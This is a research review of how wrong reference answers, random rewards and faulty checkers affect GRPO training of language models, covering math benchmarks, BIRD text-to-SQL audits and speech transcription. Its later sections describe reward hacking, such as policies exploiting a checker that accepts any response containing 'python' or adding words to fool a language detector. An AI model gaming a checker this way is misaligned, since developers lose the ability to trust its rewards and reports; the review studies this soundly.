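Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three passes through the data, or about 600 steps. When every reference answer was wrong, accuracy was lower than with correct references by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, an easier competition than AIME. Accuracy was also no better than with a reward for putting an answer in a box, and on some tests it was up to 5.6 points worse. They conclude that the policy learned nothing useful from wrong references beyond the format.

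Zhu and Kang found that average accuracy across the benchmarks fell at every noise rate they tested. The loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the reference answers wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

Training on wrong references also reduced the range of problems the policy could solve. Its single-attempt accuracy was slightly higher than before training, but with several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's. A policy trained on correct references did better than all the others at every number of attempts. Single-attempt accuracy, the usual measure, therefore does not capture all of the damage.

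Responses also became shorter, by 5.2% to 23.9% on average depending on the noise rate. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with correct references to 932 with wrong ones, and even 10% noise shortened responses by 76 tokens.

Zhu and Kang attribute these effects to a loop in which training reinforces the answers the policy already tends to give. The wrong references were such answers, so rewards were on average 2.5 times as high with them as with correct references. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the corrupted run was going better. The policy's outputs also became less varied, with entropy (a measure of that variety) 9% lower on average, so it had fewer chances to find a correct solution.

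*DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework, also tested references taken from a policy's own errors, using Qwen3-4B-Base. When 90% of the references were wrong in this way, accuracy fell sharply, and a method that revises suspect references during training recovered little of the loss.

### Did the correct labels explain the earlier result?

Zhu and Kang argue that correct answers among the supposedly wrong ones inflated the earlier result. Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The MATH-500 gap between training on correct and wrong references was 5.0 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and 9.0 in Zhu and Kang's. Between noise rates of 10% and 100%, accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 points for each additional 10% of wrong references. At that rate, having 16.4% of the references correct would account for only about 1.5 points of the 4.0-point difference. The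 loss could be steeper near 100%, as the last correct references disappear, but the length of training is another possible explanation.

In Zhu and Kang's runs, the policy trained with wrong references peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, while the policy trained with correct ones improved until about step 600. Shao and colleagues compared their policies after 300 steps. The two teams may therefore have observed different stages of a similar process, in which the policy first learns to format and finish its answers and only later gets worse because of the wrong references.

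Training on wrong references scored 10.3 points higher than training with the format reward in the earlier experiment, but the same or lower in the later one. Removing the correct labels could explain only part of this change, because it would lower the score for wrong references without affecting the score for the format reward. Training with the format reward also scored much closer to clean training in Zhu and Kang's runs, possibly because of differences in prompts or training settings.

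### Why random answers did worst

Zhu and Kang also tried references unrelated to the question, such as a random whole number between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped training after two passes because earlier runs had collapsed. This is puzzling at first, because a random number should usually be inactive, and the unreachable reference 929725 did not cause a similar drop.

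The range of the numbers may explain this, though nobody has tested it. If the references are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, any whole-number answer in that range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching. A batch of 64 questions with 16 rollouts each would then contain about one match on average, and a rollout that is the only match in its group gets an advantage of +3.87. Answers such as 3/4 or √2 never match. The only behavior these rewards consistently reinforce is answering with a whole number from 1 to 1,000, which is wrong for many mathematics problems.

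When 60% of the references in Wang and colleagues' experiment were random, the other 40% were correct and could counteract the policy's accidental matches with wrong answers. Zhu and Kang's policy had no correct references, so these rare matches supplied the entire training signal. A wrong reference that has no effect on any one question can still affect training when thousands of questions share a pattern.

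### Contaminated benchmarks

Many of these results depend on Qwen models and MATH-500, and there is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included MATH-500 problems before these experiments. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to continue each MATH-500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

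| Test, with 60% of each problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word. Both Qwen models completed many problems from the older tests, but none from the two tests that appeared after the models' release.

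Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. Random rewards and the model's own wrong answers gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems, although both had raised its accuracy on MATH-500.

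This supports contamination as the explanation, but arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in other ways. Useful habits such as writing code are less likely to make a difference in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for answers close to the target, because the policy almost never matched a long decimal exactly. Memorised answers and these task differences may therefore both help explain why random rewards and wrong answers helped on MATH-500 but not on arithmetic.

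A low starting score can also make a gain look larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the model's score with ordinary prompting, such as showing it a few solved examples. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher without the standard chat format, and that the apparent gains from training mostly brought it up to that score. Lv and colleagues' starting score of 5% for Qwen2.5-7B has a similar problem, since Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% on the same test with a different prompt.

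A policy that already knows many test answers can score well whatever it learns from the rewards. This contamination weakens the claim in *Spurious Rewards* most, because its main results come from the most contaminated model and test. It weakens Lv and colleagues' claim less, because they used Qwen2.5-7B, which had memorised less. Wang and colleagues used the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was pretrained on the same text as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their MATH-500 scores should be read with the same caution.

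The problem does not undermine Zhu and Kang's finding in the same way, even though they used the same model. Memorised answers would tend to hide the damage from wrong references, and their tests included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which are newer than the model. Plesner and colleagues' results do not depend on MATH-500, but their programming problems have been public since 2021, so Qwen3 may have seen those too.

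### What random rewards reveal

Random rewards contain no information about answers, so they do not show how a policy responds to wrong references. But if random rewards can raise a test score by 21.4 points, a similar gain after training on wrong references does not prove that the policy learned from those references.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Once a token's probability has moved too far in one direction, usually by about 20%, GRPO ignores updates that would move it further that way. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, because its probability would exceed 1, so clipping can only block updates that lower it. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but after clipping the updates favour tokens that were already likely. When the team switched clipping off, the reliable gains disappeared.

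This explanation is compatible with contamination. Wu and colleagues suggest that memorised answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping makes even more likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to identify the model layers that retrieve memorised answers. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so it partly assumes what it sets out to explain.

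Others doubt both accounts. Gupta and Joshi give a competing explanation, that strong models can improve under random rewards. They argue that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal and that gains also occur outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. It also argues that its training data are uncontaminated because they are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that list does not show whether the model memorised the test questions.

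Shao and colleagues are more cautious in the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* than in the original. They now put the clipping explanation in the abstract and warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in ability.

### Comparing like with like

| Experiment | What the researchers corrupted | Share | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
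| Lv and colleagues | Reward, inverted for a whole question | 40% | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 points below clean |
| Lv and colleagues | Reward, inverted for a whole question | 30% | Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy fell to zero |
| Plesner and colleagues | Reward, flipped afresh on each pass | 20% | Qwen3 8B | Within 1 point of clean |
| Shao and colleagues | Reference, the model's own answer | Nominally 100% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0 points below clean |
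| Zhu and Kang | Reference, the model's own answer | 10% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 points below clean |
| Zhu and Kang | Reference, the model's own answer | 100% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 points below clean |
| Zhu and Kang | Reference, a random answer | 100% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |

Lv and colleagues call training robust when 40% of the rewards are inverted, while Zhu and Kang call wrong references destructive, but the disagreement is partly about wording. Linear interpolation between Zhu and Kang's results at 10% and 100% noise gives a loss of about 4.3 points at 40%, close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues found. Lv and colleagues compare the policy trained on noisy data with its starting point, whereas Zhu and Kang compare it with what clean data would have achieved. The comparison with clean data is the relevant one for someone deciding whether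 to correct a dataset.

Plesner and colleagues' results are also consistent with a small loss. Their confidence interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points, so they could easily have missed a 1.5-point loss like the one Zhu and Kang found at 10% noise.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the studies' different results to the kind of error. In their account, random flips mostly slow learning, while wrong references that follow the model's own mistakes lower its accuracy. This explains why noise that changes on every pass does little harm at low rates, but not why results differ at higher rates. Lv and colleagues' policy learned nothing with half the questions inverted. Zhu and Kang's policy lost only a few points with half the references wrong, and with all of them wrong it did about as well as with a format reward.

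At high rates, inverted rewards probably do more damage than wrong references because they reward every failure, including responses that are unfinished or have no readable answer. With a wrong reference, the policy must still finish its response and put an answer in the right place to earn the reward. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is consistent with this explanation. Fully inverted rewards ruined the policy, while using the model's own wrong answers as references left its performance roughly unchanged.

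Model family explains another part of the disagreement. Qwen models improved on MATH-500 under almost any reward, but Llama and OLMo2 models usually needed correct rewards to improve. Experiments on Qwen alone may therefore understate the harm to other models. Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments used only Qwen, though they also tested other models on database queries with errors that were already in the data.

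Plesner and colleagues' comparison of whole-group and single-rollout noise needs more runs. Testing both kinds of noise under PPO and GRPO would show whether the algorithm explains the disagreement with Lv and colleagues. It is unclear why the format reward did so much better in Zhu and Kang's experiment than in Shao and colleagues'. Training on the original and the filtered references with identical settings would separate the effect of the hidden correct answers from the effect of longer training.

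The noise rates in these experiments may not be directly comparable with those in real datasets. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, every wrong reference was an answer the policy was already inclined to give. A real dataset with 10% wrong references will usually contain some that the policy never matches, so fewer than 10% of its questions would teach the policy a wrong answer.

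## Experiments with annotation errors that were already in the data

Researchers who inject errors decide which answers to corrupt and what to replace them with. Real annotators make more errors where the material is confusing, and a single misunderstanding can lead to wrong answers on every question it affects. A policy can learn such a repeated mistake as a general rule, so experiments with injected errors may underestimate the harm from real ones as well as overestimate it.

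The strongest test is to train the same model twice on the same questions, once with the original annotations and once with corrected ones. The clearest results of this kind come from experiments on database queries.

### Queries as reference answers

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The reference answer is also a query, and the checker runs both on the database and rewards the model if the results match. BIRD, a widely used collection of such questions, adds a hint that explains terms or codes in the database, so an annotator can make a mistake in the question, the hint or the reference query.

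Several audits found such mistakes in about half or more of the BIRD questions they checked. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues, 2024) checked all 106 development questions about a bank's database. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reviewed the 498 questions of Mini-Dev, an official subset of the development set, and corrected a separate random sample of 100. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 training questions, and a larger project from the same group, *ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,500.

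| Audit | Questions | Any fault | Reference query changed or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wretblad and colleagues | 106, development (bank) | 49% | 20.7% |
| Jin and Zhu | 498, development (Mini-Dev) | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| Jin and Zhu | 100, development | 48% | 41% |
| Zhu and Kang | 600, training | 62% | Not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,500, training | 61.1% | 52.1% |

The "any fault" column includes ambiguous questions and misleading hints, so it overstates the share of wrong references. Jin and Zhu also released a version of Mini-Dev that corrects only the queries and leaves the questions and hints unchanged. That version changes 16.1% of the queries, which is closer to the share of references that fail to answer the question as written.

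A wrong query can also return the right result. One BIRD question asks which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorts lap times as text, so an 11-minute lap would count as faster than a 2-minute one. The query still returned the right driver on the original database, and it failed only after Jin and Zhu added an 11-minute lap. Training with this query as the reference could therefore have produced correct rewards on the original database.

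### Mistakes that repeat

The faults are spread unevenly across BIRD's databases. Wretblad and colleagues found them in 45% of sampled questions about Californian schools but only 15% of those about superheroes. Each of these samples had 20 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. The bank's database, where the rate was 49%, shows how confusing material can mislead annotators. One of its tables has columns named A2 to A16, and one reference query matches clients to accounts by district, which pairs each client with other people's accounts.

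An existing text-to-SQL system did best on the superhero questions. Wrong references lower a model's score by themselves, so this result may suggest, but does not prove, that annotators and models find the same questions hard.

Jin and Zhu traced many faults to a few shared misunderstandings. In nine medical questions, the annotators calculated age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which makes patients a year too old until their birthday. In six questions about a web forum, they confused the person who edited a post with the person who wrote it. In five questions about schools, they counted school districts as schools, because they had labelled the column that separates the two as not useful.

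Annotators also habitually leave out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates before counting. Without it, a student who takes two three-credit courses can be counted twice. The text-to-SQL system CHESS lost credit for correct counts on five questions because the references omitted the keyword. On two of those questions, the fine-tuned model SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators and received credit. In reinforcement learning, such references would reward a model for repeating the annotators' mistake and withhold reward for correct queries.

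Queries in BIRD's training set also often omit DISTINCT. Zhu and colleagues attribute 23% of the failures they saw in testing to models having learned not to use it.

### The same questions before and after correction

Zhu and Kang drew their 600 questions at random from BIRD's training set. They corrected 372 of them, with one author proposing each correction and another checking it. They then trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions, making ten passes through the data. The model generated 16 rollouts per question and could run trial queries before giving its final one.

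On a corrected version of Mini-Dev, the five models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected data. With 498 test questions, chance could produce a gap of about 5 points for a single model, but it is unlikely to produce gaps in the same direction for all five.

The loss is at least as large as the earlier mathematics experiments would suggest. Interpolating between Zhu and Kang's results from those experiments gives a loss of about 6 points when 62% of the references are the policy's own wrong answers. In BIRD, some of the 62% of examples with annotation errors have sound reference queries, and others have queries that probably return the right result anyway. Repeated mistakes could explain why the damage was still so large, but the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

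One training item that Zhu and colleagues corrected shows how a wrong reference query can affect a policy. The question asks for the range of basketball players' body mass index (BMI), which is weight in pounds divided by the square of height in inches, times 703. The original query takes the lowest and highest BMI over every row, so if a player's unknown weight is stored as 0, the lowest BMI is 0. The corrected query includes only players whose weight and height are both above zero.

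Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts use the simple query and the other 4 inspect the data and exclude the zeros. With the original reference, GRPO gives each simple query an advantage of +0.58 and each careful one −1.73. Correcting the reference changes these to −0.58 and +1.73. The original item therefore discourages the policy from checking for missing data, which would help on many other questions.

### What the comparison leaves open

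The experiment measures the effect of cleaning whole items, not just correcting references. Zhu and Kang do not say how many of their 372 corrections changed the question or hint. In the larger project, experts changed 26.2% of the questions, 18.2% of the hints and 52.1% of the queries. One question asked how many directors had made "at least 10" films, while its hint said more than 10. Correcting the hint removes a contradiction from the policy's input, which could help even if the reward stayed the same. A third training run with only the queries corrected would separate this effect from that of correcting the references.

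The corrected file is also slightly smaller, with 588 items compared with 600 in the original. The experts may have dropped 12 questions that the database could not answer, as they did with 1.5% of questions in the larger project. The 2% difference in size is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Ten passes over 600 questions amount to only about 90 updates, but the policy is trained on each wrong reference ten times. A single pass through a larger dataset might do less damage, because each wrong reference would be used only once. Zhu and Kang also stopped every run when the training reward levelled off. If the runs on original data had peaked before then, stopping them at their peak would have narrowed the gap.

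The test set probably biased the comparison in the opposite direction. A team at Arcwise had corrected 161 of its questions, but Jin and Zhu later counted 263 faulty ones, so about 100 questions, or a fifth of the set, still had faults. Where these faults match errors in the original training annotations, they favour the model trained on those annotations, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

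The results come from one dataset with an exceptionally high error rate, so they do not show how much a developer would gain by correcting a mathematics dataset in which 5% of the reference answers are wrong.

### A larger correction of BIRD

Zhu and colleagues produced 2,462 corrected training items. An AI reviewer suggested possible faults, one SQL expert made corrections, and a second expert worked through each item independently. Of the first-round corrections, 16.2% failed this second check, so relying on one expert would have left or introduced many errors.

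They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the five models in the earlier experiment, once on this set and once on about 9,000 original BIRD items. Accuracy was higher after training on the corrected data, by 8.2 and 9.0 points on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev and by 13.9 points on Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder collection in a different SQL dialect. The training reward rose in both runs, but in the run on the original data, accuracy on corrected test questions fell as training continued.

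The two sets did not contain exactly the same items. The original set was almost four times as large, which should have helped it, but the corrected set also came with better grading rules. For example, when a question asks for any two of an author's papers, the checker accepts any valid pair. Some of the gain may therefore come from the checker.

A policy can also learn the correctors' conventions. In one corrected training item, the query uses the keyword LIKE to match a text pattern, where an exact match might also seem reasonable. On a test question whose reference used an exact match, 93.8% of the trained model's attempts used LIKE. The same group corrected the training data and helped correct the Mini-Dev versions, so shared conventions could have inflated the gains on Mini-Dev. Shared conventions are less likely to explain the gain on Spider 2.0-Snow, which was the largest, because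 the group had not rewritten the answers there.

A later account, Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, reports improvements of 16%, 12% and 14% on three test sets for the same base model. One of these sets is the Mini-Dev version on which Zhu and colleagues found a gain of 9.0 points. The 16% may differ from that gain because it is a relative improvement or comes from a different training run. Both sources report a benefit, but its size is less certain.

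Faulty references also did harm when they were used to select a model rather than to compute rewards. Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. When Zhu and colleagues validated on original BIRD questions, they picked the model from step 30, which scored 77.3% on a corrected test set, while validating on corrected questions led them to pick the model from step 290, which scored 85.9%. This 8.6-point difference is about as large as the gain from correcting the training data.

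A reward can be wrong even when the reference query is correct, because the checker can accept a wrong query. In a pilot run, Thinking Machines found that 32.8% of positive rewards went to queries that could give a different result from the reference on another database. One query averaged the prices of individual books when the question asked for the average cost of an order. It passed because every order in the database contained one book.

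### Correct answers that the checker rejects

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for false negatives, or correct answers marked wrong, in mathematics data. A small DeepSeek model answered each problem in a version of Big-Math four times. Among responses with a properly marked final answer, a widely used rule-based checker rejected about 226,000. Two language models then compared these with the stored references, and 38.5% were marked correct by both. A manual check of 200 such responses found one mistake.

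The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, so it is much higher than the false negative rate. The dataset has over 250,000 problems, or about a million responses. If nearly all the other responses passed, the checker rejected roughly one correct answer in ten.

Nearly all of these errors came from the checker. The most common causes were answers containing words, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The two models judged each response against the stored reference, so they would usually have rejected a correct response if that reference was wrong. They identified only three wrong references, but that count is a poor estimate of how many the dataset contains.

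To correct the rewards, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck every answer that the rule-based checker rejected. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems chosen because the checker had rejected correct answers to them.

| Test | Rule-based checker | With TinyV | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | +10.04 |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% | +1.00 |
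| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | −1.21 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.65% | 32.40% | +0.75 |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | +2.64 |

Both runs used the same references, so the gain of 2.64 points does not come from better references. Almost all of it comes from HardVerify-Math, a test the team built from questions whose answers are hard for rules to check. The average gain on the other three tests was 0.18 points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the overall gain was similar, at 2.80 points, but the average on the other three tests rose by about 1.6 points.

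The missing rewards mattered most early in training. The rule-based checker found no correct rollout for about 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for about 35%. On the roughly 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but it could not learn from them under GRPO because the rule-based checker gave every rollout a reward of zero.

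Other replacements for rule-based checkers brought similarly modest gains. Gupta and Joshi cite one that graded answers far more accurately but raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points, and another that added 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. Rules miss more correct answers in science, where they recognise only 35% to 58% of them, yet Ma and colleagues' switch to a language model as checker added just 2 points on MMLU-Pro. These small gains fit the theory, since a policy can still learn from the correct answers that are rewarded.

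### Faulty tests that did little harm

Naturally occurring false positives do not always damage training either. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with unit tests. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

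Gupta and Joshi conclude that the policy could not exploit these errors. Learning to exploit a gap in one problem's tests rarely helps with the next problem, whereas a policy trained on BIRD that leaves out DISTINCT can earn a reward on every question whose annotator also left it out.

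## Whether the trained model copies the mistakes in its references

Wrong references can lead a policy to copy their mistakes or just make it worse at the task, and a test score does not distinguish the two. In the earlier question, where the true answer is 12 and the reference is 15, a policy that answers 15 after training has copied the mistake, while one that answers 9 has only got worse at the problem. To measure copying, researchers have to know which references are wrong and count how often the trained model gives exactly those wrong answers. Few studies do this, and the most direct count comes from speech recognition.

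### Counting copied words

Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, trained a small speech model to transcribe phone calls between banks and their customers. Before training, the model's word error rate on such calls (inserted, missing and substituted words as a share of the words spoken) was 66%. Whisper, an existing speech recognition system, transcribed 54 hours of calls to produce the references, which came in four versions of different quality. Human transcripts of the same calls showed which words in the references were wrong.

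The team compared supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce each reference word for word, with GRPO. In GRPO, the model wrote four transcripts of each recording, and each transcript received a reward of 1 minus its word error rate against the reference, so a partial match received a partial reward.

The fine-tuned model reproduced nearly 100% of the wrong words in its references. The GRPO model reproduced 68% of them when a reference contained a single error, and 27% when it contained eleven or more. The paper's abstract reports only the 27% figure. At that rate, the model copies about three wrong words from a reference with eleven errors, so the references with the most errors still did the most harm per call.

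| Source of references | Errors in references | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Whisper Small | 17.2% | 20.2% | 12.7% | 17.4% |
| Whisper Medium | 16.6% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 17.2% |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Human transcripts | – | 10.3% | 10.8% | 9.5% |

The last three columns show the trained models' word error rates on new calls. With references from Whisper Tiny, the GRPO model made about half as many errors as its references contained, while the fine-tuned model made more. The GRPO model's error rate was still about three points higher with bad references than with human transcripts.

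GRPO's learning rate was one-fifth of fine-tuning's, which could explain some of the difference in copying. It is unlikely to explain most of it, since the two methods did about equally well with human transcripts.

### Why many errors cancel out

Suppose a caller says "please close my account today" and the reference has "clothes" instead of "close". If all four rollouts correctly contain "close", each loses 0.2 in reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so this shared loss cancels out. If two of the rollouts also get "today" wrong, they score 0.6 and the others 0.8, which gives advantages of −1 and +1. A perfect reference would give the same advantages, so the model can still learn the word "today" from a faulty transcript.

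The error affects training only when some rollouts contain it. If one of the four rollouts has "clothes" and all four otherwise match the reference, that rollout scores 1 and the others score 0.8. Its advantage is +1.73, while each correct transcript gets −0.58. The less often rollouts contain a particular error, the less often training can reinforce it. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model on every word of the reference, including errors the model would rarely produce itself.

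Before GRPO, the wrong words appeared in only 10% to 30% of rollouts. The model made many mistakes of its own, but they were rarely the same as Whisper's. Kumar and colleagues call the mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", and their figures support this. For references with one error, the trained model's final transcripts contained the wrong word 68% of the time, more than twice the highest rate before GRPO. The comparison is rough because rollouts are sampled randomly and the final transcripts are not, but GRPO seems to have spread these errors as well as limited them.

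It is less clear why copying falls as the number of errors rises. Kumar and colleagues argue that to reproduce many errors, a rollout would have to miss the correct word many times. That explains why rollouts rarely match a whole faulty transcript. But the 68% and 27% are shares of individual words, and if errors were independent, the share would not depend on the number of errors.

The division by the standard deviation may be a better explanation, though nobody has tested it. When a reference has one error and the model transcribes the rest of the sentence correctly, rollouts differ only in whether they copy that error, so it determines the whole advantage. When a reference has eleven errors, rollouts differ in many other ways, so each error has less effect on the advantage. The kind of error may matter too. The one mistake in a good transcript is more likely to be a confusion between similar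 words that the model also makes, whereas a very bad transcript may contain words that nobody would hear in the recording.

### When the protection fails

Fine-tuning on the faulty transcripts before GRPO removed most of the protection. The wrong words then appeared in more than 95% of rollouts, and the final model copied nearly as many of them as it would have without GRPO. The four rollouts also became more alike, and the standard deviation of their rewards fell from between 0.06 and 0.09 to about 0.01, so GRPO had little difference in reward to learn from. With human transcripts, however, fine-tuning before GRPO gave the best result.

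Reasoning models are often fine-tuned on worked solutions before reinforcement learning starts. If those solutions come from the same faulty collection as the references, fine-tuning could make inactive wrong references active.

GRPO also fails when the model cannot produce anything close to a correct answer. Kumar and colleagues tried it on Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Serbian with a model trained on English. The model wrote the sounds in English-like spelling, and every attempt had an error rate above 100%. The advantages then only reflected which attempt looked most like the target language. The model needed fine-tuning before GRPO, even if the transcripts were imperfect.

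The 27% from speech is a poor guide to most reasoning tasks. A transcript with eleven errors still contains many correct words that the model can be rewarded for producing. A mathematics reference is usually a single number, so if it is wrong, it has no correct part to reward.

In reasoning tasks, the model's mistakes may also overlap more with those in its references. The speech model and Whisper had learned from different recordings and made mistakes in different places. Language models learn from much the same text as the people and models that write reference answers, so the two are more likely to share misconceptions.

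### Copying in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can detect copying from the training reward if they know what fraction of the references are wrong. If 90% are wrong, a policy that never copied mistakes could match at most 10% of the references, so any higher reward must come from matching wrong references.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced 0% to 90% of the references with the policy's most common wrong answer to each question. They used 2,048 problems that the policy solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, so it could also produce the right answer to each one. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, the training reward rose in nearly the same way at every noise rate, so the model learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. The Qwen models earned lower rewards as the noise rate increased, which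 suggests that they learned the wrong answers less readily.

Test scores showed a similar split. Most models scored close to the clean runs when up to 30% of the references were wrong. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, but Llama's scores fell once half or more were wrong, as did Qwen's on graph puzzles, which are rare in its training text. Memorised test answers may have helped Qwen in mathematics, as in earlier experiments, but they cannot explain the rise in Llama's training reward.

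Rahman and colleagues argue that Llama often attaches an answer to a question without deriving it. They had a language model judge whether the reasoning in correct responses supported the final answer, and for Llama on mathematics it often did not. A policy that learns answers this way should learn 12 about as easily as 15. They also trained the base version of Llama on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. After this training, reinforcement learning with 70% wrong references improved the model's test scores, while the standard instruction-tuned version's scores stayed flat or fell. They do not report how many of the wrong answers the improved model copied.

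Yang and colleagues provide a rough upper limit on copying for another model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They made half the references wrong by replacing them with incorrect answers from the policy's current rollouts. Early in training, the policy's most common answer became correct on more than 60% of the affected questions, so it could have matched the wrong reference on fewer than 40%. The affected questions later fell behind the others. These wrong references could change from one pass to the next, and the model might have more time to learn a fixed one.

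Their comparison of active and inactive references also suggests how much harm copying does. The inactive references were strings that the policy was very unlikely to write, so it could not learn them.

| Share of wrong references | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
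| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Active references did more harm than the other kind at every noise rate. When 90% of the references were active, the policy ended up worse than the untrained model, which averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the others. The gap between the two kinds varies unevenly in mathematics, from 0.6 to 14.5 points. On the other subjects it grows from about 4 points to 8 and then 26 as the noise rate rises, even though the policy trained only on mathematics, so the harm from active references reaches well beyond the questions they belong to.

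### A single wrong answer, repeated

The experiments with one training question, described earlier, show that a policy can learn to give a wrong reference answer almost every time. Before training, the model gave the slightly wrong answer 12.8 to the wind-pressure problem in only 6.3% of its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* trained it with 12.8 as the reference, and in fewer than 100 steps the policy matched that answer close to 100% of the time.

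This training repeated one question far more than usual. Each step used 128 copies of the question with eight rollouts each, so about 64 of the 1,024 responses would have contained 12.8 at the start. In an ordinary dataset, the question would appear once per pass, and its eight rollouts would include a 12.8 only about 40% of the time. A rare wrong answer can become the model's usual one, but this takes many more passes than most training runs make.

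The evidence that learning a wrong answer does extra damage is also weaker than it first appears. The policy that learned to answer 4 did worse on MATH-500 than the policy trained with 929725 as its target, which never learned to give that answer. But the two did nearly the same on the AIME 2024 competition, where the first scored 9.2% and the second 9.6%, while the policy trained with 12.8 as its target scored 17.5%.

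Wang and colleagues also trained on a geometry problem whose reference answer was already wrong in the dataset. The policy hardly ever gave that wrong answer. Its MATH-500 score still rose from 36.0% to 54.0%, but training on most other single problems raised it to between 64% and 74%. As with 929725, the policy lost part of the benefit of training but did not learn the mistake.

### Mistakes that become habits

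Annotators repeat their mistakes, so a policy may earn rewards on many questions by learning one of them. Egashira and colleagues studied this by adding consistent errors to a checker for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When trained with an accurate checker, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
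|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Delay, then a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Plateau below the clean level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau below the clean level |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

False negatives caused only a delay because the policy could find another way to give the right answer. Qwen switched to Chinese when the checker rejected English. OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

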